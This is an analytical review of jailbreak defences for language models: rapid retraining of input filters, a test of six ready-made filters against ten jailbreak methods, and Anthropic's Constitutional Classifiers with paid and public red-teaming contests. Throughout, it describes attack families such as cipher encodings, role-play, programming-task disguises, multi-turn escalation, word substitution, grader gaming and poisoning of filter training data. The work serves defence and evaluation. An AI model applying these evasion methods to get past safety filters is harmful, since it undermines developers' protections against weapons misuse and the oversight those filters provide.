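Filters need new training data because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some attacks will get through, and focusing on finding them and quickly blocking similar ones.

The process starts when a monitor or a person finds a successful jailbreak. A language model summarises its strategy, then writes new prompts in the same style that ask for different harmful things. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 of these variants for each strategy. They mixed them with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned an input filter on the mixture. They then adjusted the filter's threshold so that it refused the same share of harmless requests as before.

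The researchers tested this with six jailbreak strategies and three chat models behind the filter. They also altered each strategy, for example by changing the code or adding a disguise, and kept the altered versions out of the training data. After training on variants of one example per strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent for the original strategies and 93.6 per cent for the altered ones.

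The variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the one observed example, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the average fell to about 1.3 per cent. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently.

Peng and colleagues compared this with four other ways to use the same examples. The method that came closest on the original strategies used a language model to write text-matching rules, which cut the success rate more than fifteenfold after one example. These rules did much worse on the altered attacks, since a slightly reworded attack may no longer match an exact pattern.

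All five methods refused more harmless requests, but the fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more. The test may overstate the filter's performance, because the harmless requests in its training and test data both came from WildChat. The researchers also used conversations already screened for inappropriate content, so the test probably contained few of the borderline questions that are hardest for filters to classify.

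The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until it passed the new filter. Rapid response suits harms that take many exchanges, because the developer has time to react. It offers little protection if the first successful answer is enough to cause serious harm, and none until someone notices the jailbreak.

The approach also lets attackers contribute to the filter's training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can poison this updating process.

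### Safeguards for the training data

A developer can vet annotators before giving them work, which should make it harder for one person to join under several names. None of the experiments above tested this. Vetting does little to protect feedback from the public, because anyone can open an account.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, though they did not test this either. Simple arithmetic suggests this could help a great deal. If the developer assigns the work at random, attackers who make up 5 per cent of annotators would control both steps in only 0.25 per cent of comparisons. They would need to make up about 22 per cent of annotators to control both steps in 5 per cent of comparisons. Even then, more than three-quarters of their triggered prompts would go to honest annotators, whose correct labels would train the reward model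 to ignore the trigger.

Developers can also give some comparisons to two annotators and look for people who disagree with their colleagues unusually often. But disagreement has many innocent causes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult questions, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators.

If honest annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time, as in Anthropic's early project, someone who reversed every choice would agree with colleagues 37 per cent of the time, and 100 shared comparisons would easily expose them. Someone who reversed one choice in ten would agree about 60 per cent of the time, and telling this apart from bad luck would take around 1,400 shared comparisons. But if each attacker reversed only one choice in ten, half of all annotators would have to take part to poison 5 per cent of the data. Checking agreement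 therefore makes it hard to poison a large share of the data unnoticed, but it is much weaker against attacks that need only 0.5 per cent.

Another option is to design training so that wrong labels do less damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier methods for fixed preference datasets mostly dealt with random errors rather than deliberate ones. An attacker's errors are harder to average out because they all push the model in the same direction.

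Tracking where data came from would help a developer limit how much any one person contributes and remove the work of anyone who turns out to be malicious. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack a full record of how their preference data was made. For rapid response, the record should link each generated variant to the jailbreak it came from, so the developer can remove all variants of a suspect example at once. These records don't detect poison by themselves, and the studies above did not measure how much they help.

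A retrained filter also needs testing before release, on harmless traffic it was not trained on. Peng and colleagues' measurements show that such a test is practical, but a serious fault may barely change the overall refusal rate. If questions about bleach made up 0.1 per cent of traffic, a filter that blocked all of them would raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The developer should therefore compare the old and new filters on each subject, using enough requests per subject to detect a change.

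The developer also needs to test the new filter on a separate set of known jailbreaks, including ones the old filter caught, because harmless traffic can't show whether the new filter has started to miss attacks. If the new filter fails either test, the developer can keep the old one running while someone examines the latest training data. Neither test is likely to reveal a fault that appears only with an unknown trigger.

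## Six content filters tested against ten known jailbreak methods

Companies that run language models can use ready-made content filters instead of training their own. Xin and colleagues tested six of these filters against ten published jailbreak methods. They concluded that filters currently have the advantage, since at least one filter could detect nearly every method. The results show that a good filter stops most attacks that target only the model. But some filters also block many harmless requests, and nobody in this test tried to defeat the filters themselves.

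### The filters and the attacks

OpenAI's moderation API and LlamaGuard detect harmful content. The API is a hosted classifier that scores text for each of several kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. LlamaGuard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. PromptGuard, also from Meta, and InjecGuard are small classifiers that detect attempts to manipulate a model, whatever the subject. InjecGuard was also trained not to flag a prompt just because it contains words common in attacks.

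GradSafe uses the internals of another language model, here Llama 2. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which indicates how training on that pair would change the model's weights. Jailbreak prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe flags any prompt whose gradient is close enough to the pattern typical of jailbreaks, but it can't check answers.

The sixth filter, o3, is a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers simply asked it whether each text described harmful behaviour.

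They took their test prompts from five existing collections and removed those that overlapped in meaning. This left 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They attacked five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

Two of the ten attack methods search automatically for wording that makes the model comply. Three use another language model to write or revise the prompt. Three disguise the request, for example by setting it in a story or splitting it into pieces. One turns the request into a programming task, and one builds up to it over several turns of conversation. The open-weight models were tested against nine of the methods, and the two OpenAI models against eight, including the multi-turn method.

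### What the filters caught

The filters' clearest success was against one of the automatic search methods, which got harmful answers from GPT-4-Turbo 97 per cent of the time. Five of the six filters flagged all of its prompts, and the sixth, GradSafe, flagged 54 per cent.

The filters differed more against other methods. The table gives results for GPT-4o. Without filters, the programming-task method succeeded against this model 71 per cent of the time, and the multi-turn method 43 per cent.

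| Filter | Programming task: prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Passed both | Multi-turn: prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 10% | 59% | 41% | 76% | 10% | 23% |
| LlamaGuard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 95% | 11% | 4% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 0% | – | 100% | 97% | – | 3% |
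| o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 98% | 39% | 1% |

The programming-task results are a good argument for checking answers as well as prompts. LlamaGuard flagged only 39 per cent of the prompts, in which the request was hidden, but 85 per cent of the answers, because the model's answers revealed the request.

In the multi-turn attack, LlamaGuard was much better at detecting harmful prompts than harmful answers. GPT-4, the judge, rated 43 per cent of the answers harmful, but LlamaGuard flagged only 11 per cent of all answers, so it missed at least about 74 per cent of those GPT-4 rated harmful. Xin and colleagues attribute the high detection rate for prompts to the conversation being recognisably harmful by the end.

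GradSafe missed every programming-task prompt but caught nearly all the multi-turn ones. According to Xin and colleagues, GradSafe depends heavily on a meaningful question followed by a reply that starts with "Sure", and many disguised prompts don't fit that format.

These pass rates are not success rates, as noted earlier, but they do limit what the success rates can be. If $A$ is the attack success rate without filters and $P$ is the pass rate, the success rate $S$ against the whole system must satisfy

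$$\max(0,\; A+P-1) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(A,\, P)$$

For the programming-task method, the moderation API cut the success rate from 71 per cent to between 12 and 41 per cent. LlamaGuard cut it to at most 13 per cent, and o3 to at most 2 per cent.

Xin and colleagues compare $P$ directly with $A$, which can mislead in either direction. One of the disguise methods succeeded on GPT-4o 5 per cent of the time, yet 13 per cent of its attempts passed LlamaGuard. Most of the attempts that passed had failed on the model, so the higher figure does not mean that the filter made the attack more effective. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on another jailbreak detector, avoids this problem by reporting the pass rate separately from the success rate against the model and filter combined.

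A few numbers in Xin and colleagues' tables can't be right. In one case, they report that PromptGuard flagged 99 per cent of prompts but had a pass rate of 29 per cent, when at most 1 per cent could have passed. The patterns that recur across several models are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

### Harmless prompts that the filters flagged

The researchers also ran the filters on the harmful prompts in their original wording, without any jailbreak, and on the harmless counterparts:

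| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt, even though a prompt needed a combined jailbreak and injection score of at least 0.99 to be flagged. Its near-perfect detection of jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that it can tell them apart from harmless prompts.

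Other researchers got very different results from PromptGuard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that PromptGuard flagged only 0.6 per cent of a different set of harmless prompts. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) placed the filter in front of Vicuna, one of the open-weight models that Xin and colleagues used, and ran one of the same automatic search attacks. The attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent without a defence. Xin and colleagues had reported that none of these attacks got past PromptGuard. The two teams used different harmful prompts and may have set up the filter differently, so it makes sense to test PromptGuard in one's own system before using it.

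InjecGuard detects attempts to manipulate the model, and openly asking for something harmful isn't one, so its 47 per cent is less of a failure than it appears. It flagged every programming-task prompt, while LlamaGuard missed most of them, so the two might work well together. Xin and colleagues did not test combinations, but if a service blocked anything either filter flagged, the false-positive rate would be between 6 and 12 per cent.

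Many of the mistakes involved innocent requests that contained an alarming word, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology or a poem about the Holocaust. The most common subject was physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Some of the supposedly harmless prompts are debatable, though. One asks how to access a cash machine remotely, and it might be reasonable for a filter to block that.

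The test also left out harmless prompts that imitate the format of the attacks, such as a long role-play for a novelist or a programming exercise about decoding a message. Its harmless prompts match the harmful ones in topic but not in format. A filter that flagged every prompt in these formats would catch many jailbreaks without adding any false positives in this test, but in real use it would wrongly flag legitimate requests from novelists and programmers.

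In another respect, the test was harder than ordinary use, because most people never ask about bombs. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8 per cent, although more than half came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. GradSafe flagged three of the 1,805, or 0.17 per cent, about one-seventieth of its rate in the topic-matched test. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that Llama Guard classified 98 per cent of everyday prompts correctly, a 2 per cent error rate that is close to the 1.8 per cent in *HE-Guardrail*. *GuardrailAgent* reports only 0.1 per cent for the newer Llama Guard 4.

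### How many flags are correct

Half the prompts in the test were harmful, and 94 per cent of the prompts that LlamaGuard flagged really were harmful. This figure, called precision, would be much lower in a real service because harmful prompts are much rarer. If $b$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

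Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 96 per cent of harmful prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it would block 960 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 59,940 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.6 per cent of the 60,900 blocked prompts would be harmful.

With o3's detection rate of 99 per cent and false-positive rate of 14 per cent, the precision would be 0.7 per cent. So the filter that catches more harmful prompts is wrong more often when it flags something. Precision here depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate, because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

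The 6 per cent false-positive rate comes from deliberately difficult prompts, so the estimate that 1.6 per cent of flags are correct is probably too pessimistic for a general chat service. At the same detection rate, about 5 per cent of flags would be correct with a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent, and about half with a rate of 0.1 per cent. A service for historians or security researchers, whose harmless questions often resemble harmful ones, might be closer to the original 1.6 per cent.

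Even if 5 per cent of flags are correct, a single flag is weak evidence against the person who wrote the prompt. A service that closed accounts after one flag would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Running a filter also takes time and money. LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds to check both the prompts and the answer in a multi-turn attack, while o3 took about 7 seconds. (The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but the seconds in its table are more plausible because a reasoning model could hardly finish in 7 milliseconds.) Each o3 check cost just under one cent, or about $9,600 a day for a million conversations a day. GradSafe took about 41 seconds, too long for a live chat.

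### Whether the filters are winning

One argument for the filters is that nearly every attack is detected by at least one of them. This is a weak standard when one of the six flags everything. A service also has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming.

Without PromptGuard, the claim depends mostly on o3, which let through fewer than 10 per cent of attempts in nearly every combination of method and model. But it was also the most expensive filter and blocked 14 per cent of the harmless prompts.

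LlamaGuard is the more practical choice, with few false positives and hardly any delay, but disguising the prompts considerably reduced its detection rate. It flagged 96 per cent of harmful prompts in plain wording. After another language model rewrote them to get past GPT-4o, LlamaGuard flagged 38 per cent of the rewritten prompts and 25 per cent of the answers, and 48 per cent of attempts passed both checks. The moderation API did slightly worse, letting 50 per cent of attempts through.

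The models are also old, and most users now have access to ones that refuse jailbreaks much more reliably. That should make the whole system safer than these results suggest. But greater capability can help an attacker. The programming-task method succeeded 12 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 71 per cent on GPT-4o, probably because a weaker model often can't work out what the disguised request says. A heavily disguised prompt that passed the filters and then confused an old model might get a useful answer from a newer one.

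*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 newer filters on prompts, answers and the reasoning that models write before answering. Some blocked large amounts of safe content, others missed a lot of unsafe content, and only a few struck a reasonable balance. Requests in code or cipher remained a weakness.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) found the same weakness in models without filters. They tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters against five kinds of attack. Requests disguised by encoding, odd spelling or a change of language worked best overall, with 62.3 per cent of answers at least partly harmful. But only 7.1 per cent were harmful without heavy caveats or missing details.

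They also tried four simple defences on two of the models, with 20 prompts each. A blacklist of suspicious phrases cut the attack success rate from 50 to 35 per cent on one model and from 45 to 25 on the other. A filter based on unusual characters and mixed scripts had no effect. A reminder in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests however they were framed worked best, cutting the rates to 10 and 5 per cent.

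We can infer little from these results about the filters that Xin and colleagues tested, because none of the four defences was a trained classifier. The results are also uncertain. The automatic judge counted an answer as a success if it couldn't find a standard refusal phrase, and it didn't recognise phrases with curly apostrophes. At least 80 of the 472 answers it counted as successes in the main experiment were refusals. The blacklist blocked none of 10 harmless prompts, but that is a very small sample. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often the reminder made a model refuse harmless requests.

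Throughout the field, measured attack success rates can depend heavily on the judge. When Chen and colleagues had 19 automatic judges assess the same attack method on Vicuna, the judges' estimates of its success rate ranged from 2 to 98 per cent. Xin and colleagues report pass rates that don't depend on a judge, but they compare them with success rates that do.

### Attacks aimed at the filter

The most important limitation is that the attacks were not designed to evade the filters. An automatic search method keeps a change of wording if it makes the model more likely to comply, whether or not a classifier would flag the new wording. Many of the resulting prompts still state the harmful goal openly, surrounded by text that gets the model to comply. Xu and colleagues also observe that most jailbreaks rely on strategies designed by people and reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to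 detect.

An attacker who knew about the filter would look for wording that got past both the filter and the model. Xin and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because the methods that best evaded detection in their test tended to be less effective on the model. This may be because requests that are harder to recognise are also harder to answer. If so, a filter would be useful even against attackers who evade it, because they would get worse answers.

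Tests of adaptive attacks are much less encouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including several filters, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The filter tests used injected instructions instead of requests for harmful content, so the figure doesn't apply directly to LlamaGuard or o3, but it supports the earlier warning about testing a defence only against old jailbreaks. In the next case, Anthropic paid people to attack its own filters directly.

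Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. A jailbreak copied from a website is much like the attacks in this test, and a filter like LlamaGuard would often stop it.

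## Constitutional Classifiers: input and output filters trained from written rules

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These filters block only detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their scope is much narrower than that of the ready-made filters in the previous test.

The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to build such a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

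The paper covers two systems. Human attackers spent two months trying to break a prototype, which refused far too many ordinary requests to be usable. A later version, which filters only chemical weapons content, refused few ordinary requests, but the paper tests it only against machine-generated attacks.

### From written rules to training examples

Both systems start from a constitution, a plain-English list of the content that the filters should block or allow. The chemical-weapons constitution forbids help with obtaining, producing or weaponising the substances in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows questions about common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry. It also allows content about counterfeiting money, because this filter covers only chemical weapons and leaves other crimes to the model's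 safety training.

The researchers had a helpful-only model write questions and answers for every category, and used another language model to discard refusals. They then made many variations of the text by translating it, rephrasing it and wrapping it in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. Contractors supplied more harmless text. For the prototype, the researchers also had a language model invent new attacks. They kept only those that obtained a real answer to the forbidden question, since training on weaker attacks had made the filters worse.

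Adding harmless examples written from the rules about allowed content to the training data improved the filters' detection of attacks by more than 40 per cent. These examples help because a filter that can't tell a chemistry lesson from a weapon recipe gives both a high score. The developer then has to raise the blocking threshold to let the lesson through, which also lets some recipes through.

The input filter is a fine-tuned language model that receives the whole prompt inside a template describing the task. The researchers trained it to block attempts to teach the chatbot a cipher or private code, regardless of the message, because the output filter might not be able to interpret a coded answer. The input filter would probably also block harmless uses, such as a child exchanging secret messages with the chatbot.

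### An output filter that can stop an answer midway

Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it. An output filter that checked only the finished answer would either delay the display or act after the user had read everything. The filter therefore estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

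Each training example is an answer of $T$ tokens with a label $y$, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\, p_{T'}\big)$$

Here $p_{T'}$ is the filter's estimate, after the first $T'$ tokens, of the probability that the answer is harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, the binary cross-entropy, equals $-\log p_{T'}$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p_{T'})$ for a harmless one, so it is small when the estimate is right. The loss adds up this error at every token, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$. It discourages the filter from fitting quirks of the training examples.

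The researchers changed the definition of the estimate as training went on. If $s_{T'}$ is the filter's raw score after token $T'$, then

$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\, s_{T'} + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} s_{\tau}$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so the estimate is at first the current score. The weight rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, and from then on the estimate is the highest score so far.

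Suppose the filter checks a harmless recipe for mustard and scores three tokens in a row at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. If training uses the current score at each token, the errors are 0.11, 2.30 and 0.11, or about 2.5 in total. If it uses the highest score so far, the third error is also 2.30 and the total rises to about 4.7. The heavier penalty matches how the service works, because a single score of 0.9 would have stopped the recipe regardless of later scores. The researchers didn't use the highest score from the beginning because correcting only the highest-scoring token can make training unstable.

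A filter of this kind can still act too late. The researchers tested this with 10,000 jailbreak attempts on the later version, and the two filters together blocked 96.7 per cent. In 117 attempts (1.17 per cent), the output filter cut off the answer only after it had revealed something harmful.

### Two months of paid attacks

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers fine-tuned both filters from that model. They recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws. Of the 405 people they invited, 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants knew how the system worked and could keep adjusting their attacks. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions.

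The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious end of that range. But the estimate relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves, which may be too high.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, and the researchers analysed 85 after removing duplicates and attacks on the wrong subject. In nine reports, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. When the researchers required the full detail, the model answered no more than five questions in any single report, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

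One report did seem to answer everything at first, because a fault in how Anthropic had installed the output filter let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. That is roughly a paragraph, which would have been enough to reveal the passage that set off the filter. Testing the classifier on stored answers would not have exposed the fault, because the classifier itself was working.

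The prototype's most serious weakness was that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The participants were therefore attacking much stricter filters than paying customers would tolerate. Their failure is good evidence that filters this strict can withstand determined attackers, but it doesn't show that filters can do so while refusing few ordinary requests.

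Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the contest aimed only at a universal jailbreak. He argued that a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Participants found such methods, and Anthropic paid $95,000, most of it for partial successes.

How much partial answers matter depends on how many steps an attacker has to get right. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. They assume that a novice with full instructions completes each step 95 per cent of the time, and one with half the detail 50 per cent of the time. Based on their most successful participant, they suppose that an attacker gets full instructions for 60 per cent of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

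$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

For a project with 50 steps, the chance of finishing is about 8 per cent without filters ($0.95^{50}$) and about two in a million with them ($0.77^{50}$). This makes success about 36,000 times less likely, compared with about 100,000 times in the researchers' own simulation. For a project with ten steps, the same assumptions make success only about eight times less likely. The model also leaves out asking again after a step goes wrong, which the researchers accept real people could do. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for harms that need only a few good answers.

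### Grading answers by rubric

Nobody could check whether an answer was useful by following it, so the researchers built a rubric for each forbidden question. They had a helpful-only model answer the question five times, and a language model listed the key phrases in these answers by topic. The combined list was the rubric. If a rubric had 12 topics and a typical helpful-only answer covered eight, a participant's answer would have to cover four to count as half as detailed.

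This method rewards an answer for mentioning the right things, whether or not it would help anyone. Participants took advantage of this in the highest-scoring reports, mostly by rewording the question to make it vague and innocent or by asking for very long answers that were bound to include many of the key phrases. In the earlier example of an assistant that must not reveal the endings of detective novels, the rubric for one novel might list the library, the altered will and the butler. A long essay on how country-house mysteries usually end might mention all of these without giving away the murderer.

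Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly beat the grading system rather than the filters. If they are right, the partial successes look more dangerous than they were. The lack of a universal jailbreak also becomes more convincing, because nobody answered all ten questions even under lenient grading. However, participants could claim their money once an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a better one. The researchers also acknowledge that the rubric may have missed some harmful answers.

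The choice of grader matters here too, as it did for the 19 judges that Chen and colleagues compared. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked four automatic judges against human verdicts. People judged about 45 per cent of the answers harmful, while the automatic judges ranged from 3 to 53 per cent, as calculated from Gao's figures. Those judges were small models, whereas Anthropic's graders were more capable and had a reference answer. Grading could still account for a small difference between two systems, but a fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent is much harder to explain that way.

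### The same attacks against each layer

The researchers measured how much each layer contributed by running a random tenth of the prompts from the two-month contest on four versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | – |
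| Safety-trained model | about 14% | 7 in 8 still succeeded |
| Safety-trained model with input filter | 2% | 1 in 7 still succeeded |
| Safety-trained model with both filters | 0.5% | 1 in 4 still succeeded |

The 16 per cent looks surprisingly low, since a helpful-only model refuses almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. If someone replaces the name of a chemical with a word for a sauce and the model takes it literally, the answer will be about sauce and will fail the rubric with or without safeguards.

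About 84 per cent of these attacks would therefore have failed without the safeguards. The fairer measure of the safeguards' effect is the fall in the attack success rate from 16 to 0.5 per cent, a 32-fold reduction. It is technically correct that the full system stopped 99.5 per cent of the attacks, but that figure includes those that would have failed anyway.

Safety training appears to have done very little here, partly because people attacking a safety-trained model don't spend much time on plain requests that it will certainly refuse. The participants were also adapting to the filters, which makes the fall from 14 to 2 per cent more impressive. But these were the strict filters that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

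### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

The fractions in the table multiply to the overall reduction, 7/8 × 1/7 × 1/4 = 1/32, because each fraction covers only the attacks that got past the earlier layers. If a developer instead tests every layer separately on the full set of attacks, multiplying the results can give the wrong overall figure.

Suppose the output filter, tested alone, let through one in ten of the attacks that defeat the safety-trained model (an invented figure). Multiplying would predict a success rate of 14 per cent × 1/7 × 1/10, or 0.2 per cent, but the measured rate with both filters is 0.5 per cent. The prediction would be too low because the input filter had already removed the obvious attacks, and the output filter would miss a larger share of the better disguised ones that remained.

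The size of the error depends on how strongly the layers' failures are correlated. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attacks that get past each of two layers, the share that gets past both, in the notation of Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer lets through 10 per cent of attacks and they fail independently, $\rho$ is 0 and only 1 per cent get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5 per cent. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, $\rho$ is 1 and the second layer adds nothing. At any correlation below that, two such layers are still better than one.

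Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023, and used a search program to attack each one separately and then all of them together. A guard classifier provided nearly all the protection, so they repeated the test without it. Attacks on the strongest of the other six safeguards succeeded 65 per cent of the time. The predicted success rate against all six together was 47 per cent, based on how many harmful requests had beaten every safeguard in separate attacks. When the researchers attacked the combination directly, the rate was 57 per cent.

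The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. But false refusals accumulated, from at most 39 per cent of a set of harmless prompts with any single safeguard to 83 per cent with all seven. The model was old and several of the safeguards barely affected the attacks, so two good filters could well combine better. Even so, the results suggest that testing safeguards separately is an unreliable way to estimate the strength of a system that combines them.

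Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the correlation between safeguards' failures came mostly from the requests rather than from similarities in how the safeguards work. Some harmful questions are easier to get answered than others whatever the defence. The questions in Anthropic's contest also varied in difficulty. The hardest of the ten was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of questions could have changed the results considerably.

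Software engineers had the same problem long before language models existed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's experiment on multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. The teams' programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

Anthropic's input and output filters may share blind spots because the researchers fine-tuned both from the same model, on examples generated from the same constitution. If the constitution left out a type of dangerous request, neither filter would have learned to block it. But the filters check different text, and the answer to a disguised question often lacks the disguise. The researchers also trained the input filter to block coded conversations because the output filter would have trouble detecting them.

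### A version that people could use

For the later version, the researchers fine-tuned the filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller, cheaper model, and used them to guard an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They greatly expanded the rules on allowed content, used more training data and adjusted the thresholds to limit false positives.

In the chemical-weapons test, Sharma and colleagues attacked this version with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Some used techniques they had kept out of the training data, and others specifically targeted filters. They report that 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, and 4.4 per cent succeeded when the filters were added. No single technique got the model to answer all ten test questions.

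The safety-trained model failed against 86 per cent of attacks in this synthetic test but only 14 per cent in the comparison of layers, mainly because the researchers chose the prompts differently. For the synthetic test, they discarded any prompt that didn't get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the success rate without safeguards was 100 per cent by design. They also set a lower threshold for success. An answer had to cover only about a quarter as many topics as a typical helpful-only answer, with a minimum of two, although another language model then had to confirm that it answered the question.

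The filters had little effect on ordinary users. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. That increase was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

Those refusals would barely affect chemistry students but might badly frustrate research chemists. The filters wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, but 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a collection written to be hard even for specialists. Among 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6 per cent by itself and the filters blocked another 3.4 per cent. Larger classifiers made fewer false flags at the same level of protection but cost more to run.

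The filters added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, and the input filter accounted for about 97 per cent of that increase. Both filters cost the same per token, but the average prompt in the researchers' sample, including earlier conversation and documents, was about 19,300 tokens long, while the average answer was about 600.

Anthropic compared the trained filters with an alternative that needs no training, which is to prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify each exchange. It tested three versions of this: with instructions alone, with written reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 worked examples. The trained filters ran on a smaller model and cost less, yet they stopped more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests than any of the three.

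The researchers also ran the contest prompts against filters built with the improved method but covering the prototype's wider range of weapons. Attacks succeeded less often than against the prototype, and the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic fell from about 44 per cent to 1.74 per cent. But the participants had devised those prompts to defeat the prototype, so the test did not show how the improved filters would fare against people who could adapt to them.

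### The public challenge

Anthropic ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Two days into the test, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the prompt had to include parts of the answer to one question. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

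The successful methods included ciphers and encodings, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. The success of ciphers is surprising because the researchers had specifically trained the input filter to block them. Presumably the winners found encodings that differed enough from the training examples.

Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants who passed at least one level together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. This is close to the effort in the earlier contest, but the results aren't directly comparable. The challenge covered one type of weapon and had eight questions instead of ten. Its participants could also use an automatic grader to check quickly whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas participants in the earlier contest could usually resubmit a report only once. A real attacker would have to judge the chemistry without a grader.

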